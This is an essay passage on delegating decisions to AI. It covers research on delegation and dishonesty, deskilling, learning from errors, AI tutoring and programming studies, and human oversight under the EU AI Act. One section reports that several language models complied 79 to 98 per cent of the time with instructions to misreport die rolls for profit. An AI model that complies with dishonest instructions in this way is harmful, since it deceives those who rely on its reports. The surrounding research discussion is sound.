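A person can also keep her moral judgement and use a machine to avoid acting on it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 6 after rolling a 2 earned them an extra four cents. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 participants to four ways of reporting.

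| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Told it which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest training data | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Turned a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit" | About 15% |

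In a second experiment with 801 participants, people in the machine groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and those who did were about as dishonest as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by most people's wish to think of themselves as honest. People can turn a dial towards profit without ever spelling out the lie, whereas they can hardly avoid seeing that they are lying when they write a rule that turns every 2 into a 6. The dial also had five settings between the two extremes, which participants may have seen as compromises.

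In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a machine and another person. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. This suggests that vague goals encourage cheating more than machines do. A manager who tells her staff to meet a sales target and not to bother her with the details can avoid responsibility in much the same way.

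An organisation that replaces its staff with machines, though, removes people who might refuse to cheat. When the instructions called for full cheating, many of the people who received them reported the rolls honestly, even though they would have earned more by obeying. Three of the four language models tested complied 98 per cent of the time, and the fourth 79 per cent. An explicit ban on misreporting reduced the models' compliance, most effectively when it came at the end of each user's instructions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

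The stakes were tiny because nobody could earn more than 60 cents from the rolls, but Köbis and colleagues also ran a version of the third study about tax evasion. They measured what people did rather than how responsible they felt, and the change was immediate. These participants had not forgotten how to be honest, and presumably would have been honest if they had reported the rolls themselves, since almost everyone in the control group was. The loss of honesty comes from how the task is arranged, and an institution could reverse it by making people state exactly what they want a machine to do.

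Wiener worried that people would give a machine the wrong purpose by mistake. Köbis and colleagues' results suggest that people may also leave a purpose vague because it suits them. A prison service that tells a supplier to "reduce the cost of detention" could get a system that releases dangerous people or refuses hearings, even though no official asked for either.

### Abilities that nobody misses

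People have given up many abilities without regretting it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful because they would stop exercising their memories. The king was probably right, since few people can now recite a long epic, but hardly anyone would abolish writing to get that ability back. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) gives the examples of grinding grain, navigating by the stars and calculating with logarithm tables.

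These examples show that losing an ability can be harmless, but not that it always is. Yao separates the claim that a task or technique is no longer worth teaching from the stronger claim that the practice it involved is useless too. Using logarithm tables taught people little about fairness or evidence, but writing essays may have taught students what counts as evidence and how to tell when an argument fails. They would still need to know that even if machines wrote better essays and students never had to write one again.

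New abilities often replace old ones. An endoscopist who no longer has to search every fold of the bowel might become better at judging which growths to remove. But Yao points out that AI can make the people who design and direct a system more capable while making those who receive its finished results less so. When an agency automates its benefit decisions, for example, its software team may learn a great deal about the rules while its caseworkers forget how to explain them. Claimants would then have nobody within reach who could help them, even if society as a whole knew as much as before.

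AI can also teach. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. People given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given no help, and their gains did not differ significantly from those of people given human hints. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that AI could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning when its designers barred it from supplying answers. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors.

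These results are compatible with the Turkish experiment, because they come mostly from systems that leave the learner something to do. Yao calls such help a scaffold and contrasts it with replacement, which supplies the result and removes the chance to practise. The same chatbot can do either. But a scaffold doesn't guarantee better learning. GPT Tutor more than doubled the number of practice problems students solved, yet they did no better on the test than classmates with textbooks. Users may also prefer replacement when they need results quickly, such as a student with a deadline or a hospital with a long waiting list for scans to be read.

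### Which abilities a perfect machine would leave

Most arguments for keeping an ability rely on the machine's faults. A doctor should be able to find adenomas herself because AI misses some, and a student should learn algebra because chatbots make mistakes. These are good reasons now, but they weaken as the technology improves. Yao therefore asks which abilities people would still need if AI flawlessly did whatever they told it to do.

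Yao names five, and all of them would matter to a parole board even if a program estimated every prisoner's risk perfectly. The board would still have to set ends, such as whether parole exists to prevent crime, reward change or empty crowded prisons. It would have to give reasons, because a prisoner kept inside for a 25 per cent risk can fairly ask why 25 is too high. He and his lawyer would need to be able to contest the decision, for instance by asking whether a missed appointment should count as reoffending. The state would need to be able to refuse the program and revise the system if it regretted relying on it. Yao also values participation, because people learn to judge by judging with others. At a hearing, new board members would see how experienced ones respond to a prisoner who contradicts his file.

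Yao calls the erosion of these abilities "capacity dissolution" and distinguishes it from ordinary deskilling. A board could forget how to estimate risk without losing any of the five abilities. It could also lose them while keeping a statistician who understood the program perfectly, if no member could explain a refusal and no prisoner knew how to challenge one. The loss would not show in the results at first, because the forecasts would be as accurate as before.

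Part of this conclusion follows almost automatically from Yao's stipulation that his perfect machine has no authority to choose purposes or to answer for the results, so people must do both. Someone who thought a wise enough machine should also choose the purposes would reject that stipulation. Yao answers that such a machine would be exercising moral and political authority, and no longer just carrying out tasks. That seems right, and the disagreement then becomes about who may hold such authority, which measuring accuracy can't settle.

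It is harder to say whether people can keep the five abilities without practising the work itself. Perhaps a board member can decide how much risk is acceptable without ever having estimated a risk, just as a patient can choose between treatments without knowing how to operate. Or she may need to spend hours reading files and guessing wrongly before she learns to take a 25 per cent risk seriously. Yao believes such practice often forms judgement, but his argument is conceptual and he offers no measurements. The answer probably varies by task.

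He thinks not everyone needs to keep every ability, as long as some people understand how a system works, others can explain its decisions, and those it affects can reach them. He advises asking, before introducing a system, what people will stop learning if it works. He considers the question urgent only when the decision is consequential, when others treat the output as evidence of human judgement, and when the people affected need a way to get reasons or challenge the result. All three conditions hold for parole decisions, but none hold for autocomplete in a casual message.

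Whether the loss of skill matters for endoscopists depends on the technology. If AI found every adenoma, doctors would no longer need to search for them by eye, and the fall that Budzyń and colleagues measured would no longer matter to patients. Doctors would still have to decide whether to remove a growth from a frail 88-year-old who may not live long enough for it to become cancer, and to explain that choice to her. But a system that raises detection by only a fifth is probably still missing some adenomas, and until that changes, patients need doctors who can find them without AI.

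## Errors as part of human learning

Yao left open whether a parole board member must spend hours reading files and guessing wrongly before she can take a 25 per cent risk seriously. Some opponents of delegation think she must. They can accept that a machine makes fewer errors than she does, because they object that people must make errors to learn. Their argument has four premises.

1. People acquire judgement partly by making errors and seeing the results.
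2. Delegation removes those errors or hides them.
3. Nothing else teaches the same lesson.
4. The lesson is worth the harm that the errors do.

Therefore people should go on making some decisions that a machine would get right more often.

Whether the argument succeeds depends on how people learn and on who suffers while they do.

### Mill, Popper, Thomas and Perske

Mill wanted people to choose their own plan of life, and he expected them to make mistakes. In *On Liberty* he traced everything respectable in people to their ability to correct their errors through discussion and experience. He thought experience alone was not enough, because people need discussion to interpret it. He also held that the errors a person makes against advice do less harm than letting others force on him what they think is good for him.

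In Nautilus' *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013), the physicist David Deutsch quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's proposal to stop asking which sources of knowledge are most reliable and ask instead, "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" Popper's answer was a tradition of criticizing the content of ideas, regardless of who proposed them. A parole board that followed him would worry less about whether its members or a program were more reliable, and more about which arrangement would expose mistakes.

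The physician Lewis Thomas went further in his essay "To Err Is Human", from a 1979 collection. In passages quoted in The Marginalian's *In Praise of Being Wrong*, he wrote that mistakes are at the base of human thought and that people are "coded for error". His view doesn't straightforwardly support opponents of delegation, because he thought that computers, as extensions of the brain, had the same capacity for error, and he considered it a gift in both. Most of the errors he praised were also harmless, since they were wrong alternatives that a mind tries out before it settles on something.

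Robert Perske's 1972 article on the dignity of risk made a moral case for letting people make mistakes. He wrote about people with intellectual disabilities, whose carers often shielded them from the ordinary risks of travelling, working and forming relationships. Perske argued that such protection can be degrading because it denies people the chance to try things, fail and grow. His argument is a strong reason to doubt that fewer errors are always better.

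### When being wrong helps people learn

Much of the evidence that people learn from errors comes from classrooms. In productive failure, a teaching method that Manu Kapur developed, learners attempt a problem and fail before they are taught the solution. For example, pupils might try to invent a measure of how consistently a footballer scores before their teacher explains the standard deviation. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies between learners who started with the problem and learners who started with the lesson. Those who started with the problem learned more, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in that group did better than about 64 per cent of those who started with the lesson.

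The method does not suit everyone. Pupils in the second to fifth grades who had the lesson first did better, and *Probing boundary conditions of Productive Failure* (Mazziotti, Rummel and colleagues, 2019) also describes mixed results in earlier studies of younger pupils. The effect was larger when teachers built their explanations on the learners' own attempts, rising to 0.56 in Sinha and Kapur's data, according to *Problem solving before instruction (PS‐I) to promote learning and motivation*, the plan for a later review.

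According to the same plan, Sinha and Kapur searched only among studies that cited the founding papers on productive failure, and so may have missed others. Their correction for publication bias also raised the effect from 0.36 to 0.87. This is surprising, because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, so such corrections usually shrink an effect. The uncorrected 0.36 is the safer figure. *When Productive Failure Fails* examined 95 comparisons and identified poor fidelity to the method's design as a critical factor in its failures. That may be right, but supporters of a method could explain away almost any bad result this way.

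These studies found that it helps to fail before a lesson, but both groups got the lesson, so the results don't show that failing can replace it. A judge who passes a wrong sentence rarely has a teacher to go through it with her afterwards.

Adults at work can also benefit from errors. In error management training, people explore a new task, such as using unfamiliar software, with little guidance, and trainers tell them to expect and welcome errors. Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 studies of this method in 2008, with 2,183 participants. Trainees did slightly worse than others during the training (d = −0.15) but better afterwards (d = 0.56). The advantage was much larger on new kinds of task (d = 0.80) than on tasks like those they had practised (d = 0.20). This matters for delegation because people still have to deal with the unusual cases when a machine handles the routine ones.

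Janet Metcalfe's review *Learning from Errors* (2017) reports that people usually remember an answer better if they guess wrongly before hearing it than if they just study it. They are especially likely to correct errors they were confident about, probably because the surprise makes them pay attention. Both effects depend on hearing the right answer. A parole board member who keeps a prisoner inside because she is certain he will reoffend never finds out whether she was wrong.

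Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach found in 2019 that failure can also hinder learning. In five studies with 1,674 participants, people answered questions with two possible answers and then heard whether they were right. Either kind of feedback revealed the correct answer, yet people who heard they were wrong remembered less on a later test, even when they could earn money by learning. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's explanation is that failure threatens people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention.

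These findings are more consistent than they first appear. Pupils in a productive failure lesson aren't embarrassed to fail, since everyone does, and the trainers in Keith and Frese's studies had told people that errors were welcome. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's participants were only told that they were wrong. People seem to learn from errors when they find out about them soon, get an explanation and don't feel humiliated.

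Few errors on a parole board meet these conditions. The results take years and are known only for prisoners the board released, and a member whose decision led to a murder has a strong motive to avoid examining it. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that such intuition becomes trustworthy only through long practice in a predictable environment with good feedback. If board members learn little from their errors, they would lose little by no longer making them. So the first premise, though true of people in general, may be false of the people whose decisions a machine is about to take over.

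People also don't always need to make errors to learn. *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples* reports a very small experiment in which four participants started by studying a rule along with cases that did and did not fit it. Three of them then sorted new cases with at most one error in 72, having scored around chance beforehand, and all four completed the practice stage without a mistake. This counts against part of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim, quoted in The Marginalian's *Intuition Pumps*, that mistakes are "the only opportunity for learning or making something truly new". However, the participants were learning concepts with clear rules, so the result may not apply to concepts such as mercy, for which nobody can write down a rule.

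### The error rate at which practice works best

In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) calculated how many errors a learner should make to learn best. Their calculation is for a simple learner who has to choose between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots on a screen is drifting left or right.

Let d be the ease of the task, meaning how far the evidence lies on the correct side of the dividing line. The learner perceives d with some random noise added, which follows a bell curve. Let b be her precision, which is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so that b rises as she becomes more skilled. She gets the answer wrong when the noise carries her across the line, and this happens with probability

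error = Φ(−bd)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Practice helps by raising b. The amount by which a small rise in b reduces her errors is

gain = d · φ(bd)

where φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. Wilson and colleagues assume that she learns faster the larger this gain is. To find the best level of ease, take the derivative of the gain with respect to d and set it to zero:

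φ(bd) · (1 − b²d²) = 0

The solution is bd = 1. Her error rate is then Φ(−1), or 15.87 per cent, so she improves fastest when she gets about one answer in six wrong.

A little more skill hardly changes her answers when the task is very hard, because she is close to guessing, or when it is very easy, because she is already right. The same formula shows how fast she improves at other error rates.

| Error rate | Speed of improvement, compared with the fastest |
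|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 31% | 73% |
| 16% | 100% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 2.3% | 45% |
| 0.13% | 5% |

The best error rate is the same for beginners and experts, but experts need harder tasks to reach it. A learner who keeps practising at one level of difficulty learns much more slowly as the tasks become too easy for her. Delegation could instead make the tasks too hard. If a program settled every clear case and sent a new board member only those that were nearly a coin toss, she would be at the top of the table, where people learn almost nothing.

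Wilson and colleagues confirmed the prediction in computer simulations, including a small neural network that sorted handwritten digits and a model of how monkeys learn the task with the dots, but did not test it on people. The figure depends on the type of noise, and rises to 18 or 25 per cent for noise that produces more extreme values. Some learners have no best level of difficulty. A learner that remembered every case perfectly and weighed the evidence by the rules of probability would learn just as much whether the easy or the hard cases came first.

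Nobody should conclude that a surgeon ought to botch one operation in six. The formula counts only how fast the learner improves and treats her errors as free, which is reasonable for dots on a screen. Harm is easy to add. Suppose that each error does harm c, in the same units as the gain from practice. The level of ease that gives the largest gain after subtracting the expected harm then satisfies

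bd = √(1 + bc)

For a learner whose precision is 1, the best error rate falls to 2.3 per cent if one error does about 12 times as much harm as the most instructive case does good. If an error does 33 times as much harm, the best rate is 0.13 per cent, and she then learns at only a twentieth of full speed. Surgeons therefore have good reason to make most of their mistakes outside the operating theatre.

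### Programmers with and without an assistant

The second premise is that delegation removes or hides errors. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI help with unfamiliar work affects programmers' errors and learning. They asked 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years' experience, to complete two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used it before. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

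Participants with the AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. They were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 participants without AI ran out of time.

The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. Of the twelve people who finished without any errors, only two had worked without AI. Many errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people without AI met far more of those. Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin, notes that these errors corresponded directly to topics on the quiz. The gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need most when they check a machine's work.

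Shen and Tamkin conclude that running into errors and solving them probably helped the programmers without AI to learn. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers randomly assigned only access to the assistant and did not separately vary the number of errors. The programmers without AI also spent more time writing code themselves, which could have taught them as much as the errors did.

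Recordings of what people did with the assistant suggest that effort matters more than error.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
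| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven people who asked only about concepts met plenty of errors and did well. But the two with the highest scores had let the assistant write their code, and those who kept asking it to fix things scored lowest even though they had errors to learn from. Programmers seem to learn from an error if they work out what went wrong, and also from questioning a correct answer. These groups are tiny, and people who ask for explanations may already be more curious or more able.

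The assistant removed errors, but only people who let it do the thinking missed the lesson. Many people may prefer to let it think for them. In an early trial of the experiment, 35 per cent of participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Employers probably can't rely on staff to turn down help for the sake of their own learning.

A second experiment found a similar result. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, and then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. They may have asked because they were already struggling, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive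 programming website from 2018 to 2025 and checked their practice records for a pattern that it links to AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite contests. The study suggests that elite contests admit people who use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it.

None of this shows that AI is making people in general less skilled. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody knows yet whether it is. Experiments can measure what people learn, but they are small and short. AI companies' usage data cover millions of people but don't show what they could do without the tool.

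People in both experiments got quick feedback, so they could see their own errors. When people delegate a decision about someone else, they may never see the error. An official who wrongly refuses a claim may find out from the claimant, a colleague or an appeal. If a program refuses the claim instead, the claimant may complain to someone who had no part in the decision and doesn't know how the program reached it, so the error still harms the claimant but nobody learns from it.

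### Simulators and other people's failures

The third premise, that nothing else teaches the same lesson, is the weakest. Pilots learn from crashing in simulators, and surgeons can learn this way too. In a 2002 study by Neal Seymour and colleagues, half of 16 surgical trainees practised on a virtual reality simulator until they performed as well on it as experienced surgeons did. All 16 then did part of a real gallbladder operation under supervision. The trainees who had used the simulator made an average of 1.2 errors, against 7.4 for the others, and they were faster. The study was small, but a sixfold difference is hard to attribute to chance.

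Deutsch makes the same point more generally. He accepts that a mistake in surgery or war can kill, and concludes that people should make their mistakes in theory or in the laboratory whenever possible. Borrowing Popper's phrase, he says we should "let our theories die in our place".

People can also learn from others' errors, sometimes better than from their own. In one of Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's studies, participants learned as much from seeing someone else fail as from seeing someone else succeed, presumably because their own pride was not at stake. A 2013 study by Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 operations with a new technique. The surgeons improved more after their own successes than their own failures, but more after their colleagues' failures than their colleagues' successes. The argument from error is weaker if surgeons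 learn more from a colleague's failure than from their own, because then they don't each need to fail, as long as they hear about one another's failures.

A parole board could build a simulator from old files. Members would read the cases of prisoners the board released ten years ago, estimate each one's risk and then find out what happened. They would make hundreds of errors in a week without harming anyone, and they would learn of each error at once, which is better feedback than most real boards have ever had.

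Training on old files would leave some things out. The files contain nothing about prisoners who were refused release, so a member who is too cautious would get less correction than one who is too lenient. Members would also know that the decisions were made long ago and that they aren't responsible for the results. If Susienka is right that a good decision-maker must bear the moral weight of a decision, old files can't teach that. Simulators can teach most of what real decisions teach about predicting, but very little about being responsible. To learn that, a new member may need to make real decisions, perhaps with an experienced colleague beside her.

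### Who pays for the lesson

The last premise is that the lesson is worth the harm. Whether this is true depends on who suffers the harm and who learns the lesson. In Perske's cases they are mostly the same person. A man who takes the wrong bus on his first trip alone gets lost and learns the route. Mill's defence of error is similarly limited to conduct that mainly concerns the person acting. The argument from error is strong for choices of that kind.

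A parole board member's errors affect other people's lives. If she wrongly keeps a man in prison for two more years, he serves the time, and she can learn from the mistake only if she finds out about it. It would be grotesque to call this the dignity of risk, because her dignity would come from a risk that he bears.

Medicine has had to accept a similar arrangement, since surgeons gain experience by operating on patients while they are still beginners. The usual defence is that patients gain as a group, because accepting slightly worse care from trainees today means there will be surgeons when they or their children need one. Teaching hospitals also limit the harm by supervising trainees and, at least in principle, asking patients for consent. But patients do not share the burden equally, because those who know enough to avoid trainees often do, and trainees then practise on everyone else.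 In *Complications* (2002), the surgeon Atul Gawande admits that when his own son needed care for a heart defect, he chose a senior specialist over the trainee who had been looking after the boy.

A machine that errs less than an experienced person weakens the usual defence further. Suppose a program is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases and a trainee in 20. Over 200 real cases, she makes about 20 more errors than the program would have. If experience only ever brings her down to 12 errors in 100, those 20 people have suffered to train someone who will never decide as well as the program. Suppose instead that she learns to catch half of the program's errors without adding any of her own. She then prevents five errors in every 100 cases she checks, and after 400 cases she has made up for her 20 extra errors. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why real errors are easier to justify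 as training for someone who will correct a machine than for someone who will compete with it.

Even then, the 20 people she wronged do not benefit from the errors she catches later, and a prisoner, unlike a patient in a teaching hospital, cannot go to another board. It seems fair to ask people to bear such errors only if no simulator could have taught the same thing, an experienced colleague was there to stop the worst mistakes, and those affected could appeal. Unless these conditions are met, the argument from error does not justify letting a person decide a consequential case that a machine would decide better.

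### Errors that differ and errors that repeat

Another version of the argument concerns whole societies and doesn't require any individual to learn. People make different errors, so one person's error stands out against other people's correct answers. If everyone uses the same system, they all make the same error and nobody notices.

Suppose that 10,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to five banks. Each bank's loan officers wrongly refuse 20 per cent of them, and the banks' errors are independent, so a refusal by one bank makes a refusal by another no more likely. The chance that all five refuse the same person is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 per cent, so about three of the 10,000 can't get a loan anywhere. Each bank wrongly refuses 2,000 people, but nearly all of them can borrow elsewhere, and their repayment is evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

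Now suppose that all five banks buy the same program, which wrongly refuses only 10 per cent. Each bank makes half as many errors as before. But they all refuse the same 1,000 people, so the number who can't get a loan rises from three to 1,000, and none of them gets a chance to prove the program wrong by repaying one. Similarly, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that employers can make worse hires overall when they all rely on the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own method.

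The example depends heavily on people's errors being independent, and they often aren't. Loan officers read the same credit files, take similar training courses and share the prejudices of their society. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants belong to a group that every loan officer distrusts, and that only the other errors are independent. Each bank could still wrongly refuse 2,000 people in total, but about 1,000 would now be refused everywhere, as many as with the program. The variety among loan officers would not have helped those applicants, and each bank would be making twice as many errors as the program.

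The idea that differing errors cancel out is centuries old. *Loss* (Campolo, 2025), a history of error in statistics and computing, describes how astronomers with conflicting measurements of the same star at first picked the one they trusted most. From the late sixteenth century they increasingly took the average instead. Mathematicians later showed that this works because errors in opposite directions tend to offset one another, so the average of many imperfect observations can come close to the truth. Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann applied related reasoning to machines built from unreliable parts. He proposed sending each message along many lines at once, so that the system would work even when some of the lines failed.

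Averaging many judgments doesn't remove an error they all share, and backups add no safety if a single fault can disable them all. A society that wanted to keep the benefits of human variety while using machines could have different institutions use different systems. This would work only to the extent that the systems made mistakes on different cases, and systems that learned from the same records might make mistakes on the same ones.

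### Error in machine learning

Machine learning consists largely of correcting errors, though many people believe that machines can't learn from their mistakes. The perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, changed its settings only when it gave a wrong answer. Today's systems calculate a loss, which measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjust millions or billions of internal weights to reduce it. In a shorter essay, *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI*, Campolo says that his historical sources mostly treated error as "a quantity to be minimized".

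Astronomers averaged measurements to estimate a star's true position, which they did not know. In machine learning, as Campolo describes it, people supply the right answers in advance, and error is the distance between the system's output and what they wanted. Training can bring the system closer to those answers, but it gives the system no way to detect that they were the wrong ones to aim for.

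People sometimes discover that their idea of failure was wrong. A board member might count a released prisoner as one of her errors because the police arrested him again, then learn that he had only missed an appointment. She could conclude that the mistake was in her idea of failure, and that her forecast was fine. She could not have learned this from the arrest alone, which illustrates Mill's remark that experience needs discussion. A program trained to predict arrests would count the same case as an error and adjust its weights to predict more arrests of people like him.

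Campolo argues that measures of error do more than help reduce it. They also set norms, because someone has to decide which tasks count and what a good answer is. They now also mark the boundary between people and machines, as developers test each new model against human performance on tasks from coding to creative writing. This is close to Heßler's point that an error is always a departure from a standard that somebody chose. A parole program could bring its measured error almost to zero and still repeat, in every case, its designers' mistake of treating an arrest as equivalent to a crime.

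## Human oversight that keeps errors in view and people in practice

A parole program that counts every arrest as a crime will keep doing so until someone with the power to change it notices. European law gives that job to human overseers, who monitor an AI system in use and can correct, override or stop it. Giving overseers this authority is easier than making sure they still know enough to use it well.

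### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that select job applicants, score borrowers or estimate whether an offender will reoffend. The current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, requires providers (the companies that supply these systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to:

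- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control, where a false match could do great harm.

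Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made without human involvement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, and it binds the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must also give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

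In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. The Act's wording is also weak. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and an on-screen warning might be enough, even though Wisconsin's warnings about COMPAS had no significant effect.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that summer postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to spell out how providers can comply. A timeline from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL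 lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain systems that public authorities use, so a parole board that already uses a score may have even longer to comply.

### What an overseer needs

Article 14 requires effective oversight without defining "effective". In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can reduce risk only if she meets four conditions.

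1. Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does a form for objections that nobody reads.
2. Epistemic access: she knows enough to see the risk and to know which action would avert it.
3. Self-control: she can choose an action and carry it out. Someone who supervises self-driving cars through a long, uneventful shift may be unable to keep her mind on them.
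4. Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could use his power to override the high rankings of applicants of colour.

Philosophers commonly hold people morally responsible for an outcome if they had causal power, knowledge and self-control. Sterz and colleagues therefore sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the Nevada benefits referee misses an error because she had only five minutes to review the ruling, then on this account she was not an effective overseer, and her employer can't fairly hold her responsible for it.

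All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. They list 16 factors that help or hinder, including time pressure and conflicts between roles. For example, a recruiter whose job is to pick the strongest candidates may be a poor choice to check the selection process for unfairness. A parole board member whose chair counts how many cases she closes has a similar conflict.

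Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on this with a framework that came out of a 2025 research seminar in Germany. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. That matters because a conscientious, well-informed person can still make a system's decisions worse by overriding good ones.

Their other main addition is to divide oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, someone checks individual outputs, as a radiologist does when she corrects an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, developers or managers look at many cases together and may retrain or redesign the system. Someone who looks at a year of parole files could discover that a score is too high for everyone from one district, which a parole board member who sees one file at a time could not. In compliance oversight, an official enforces laws and contracts.

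Gaube and colleagues also break the work of oversight down into questions an institution can answer. Do the overseers get the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly? Can they act, and is there an action that would help? They turned these questions into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave the problem to the other. The same could happen under the Act's two-person rule for biometric matches unless the two people work separately. The template has helped people find gaps on paper, but this doesn't show that it reduces harm.

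### Taking over without practice

Engineers faced the problem of unpractised overseers long before AI. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described it in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants. Designers who automate everything they can leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with watching the system and taking over if it fails.

Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting the target in both directions. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may have become inexperienced again. Bainbridge adds, in a passage reproduced on the flying blog Inner Airmanship (*Isn't It Ironic, Don't You Think*, 2018), that an operator usually has to take over because something has already gone wrong. The operator then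 needs more skill than when running the process every day.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little training in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

Bainbridge also foresaw that the damage might take a generation to appear. The first supervisors of an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors never would have. Likewise, a parole board that adopts a score could see no harm for ten years, while members who learned to judge without it are still serving. Gaube and colleagues see the same dilemma with AI, and cite the Polish colonoscopy study as a sign that using a system may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it.

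Even a skilled overseer has to stay alert. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is most likely when a machine is reliable, because it is then rational to attend to something else. Someone who has checked 500 correct outputs in a row has learned that checking rarely finds an error. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced classified 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

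### Oversight as an alibi

In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore do harm. An agency can buy a faulty system, assign an official to oversee it and assure the public that a human makes the decisions. As Sterz and colleagues note, Green's remedy is institutional and calls for evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

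The EU's data protection authority, the EDPS, agrees with part of this. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) warns that adding a human does not in itself improve outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability.

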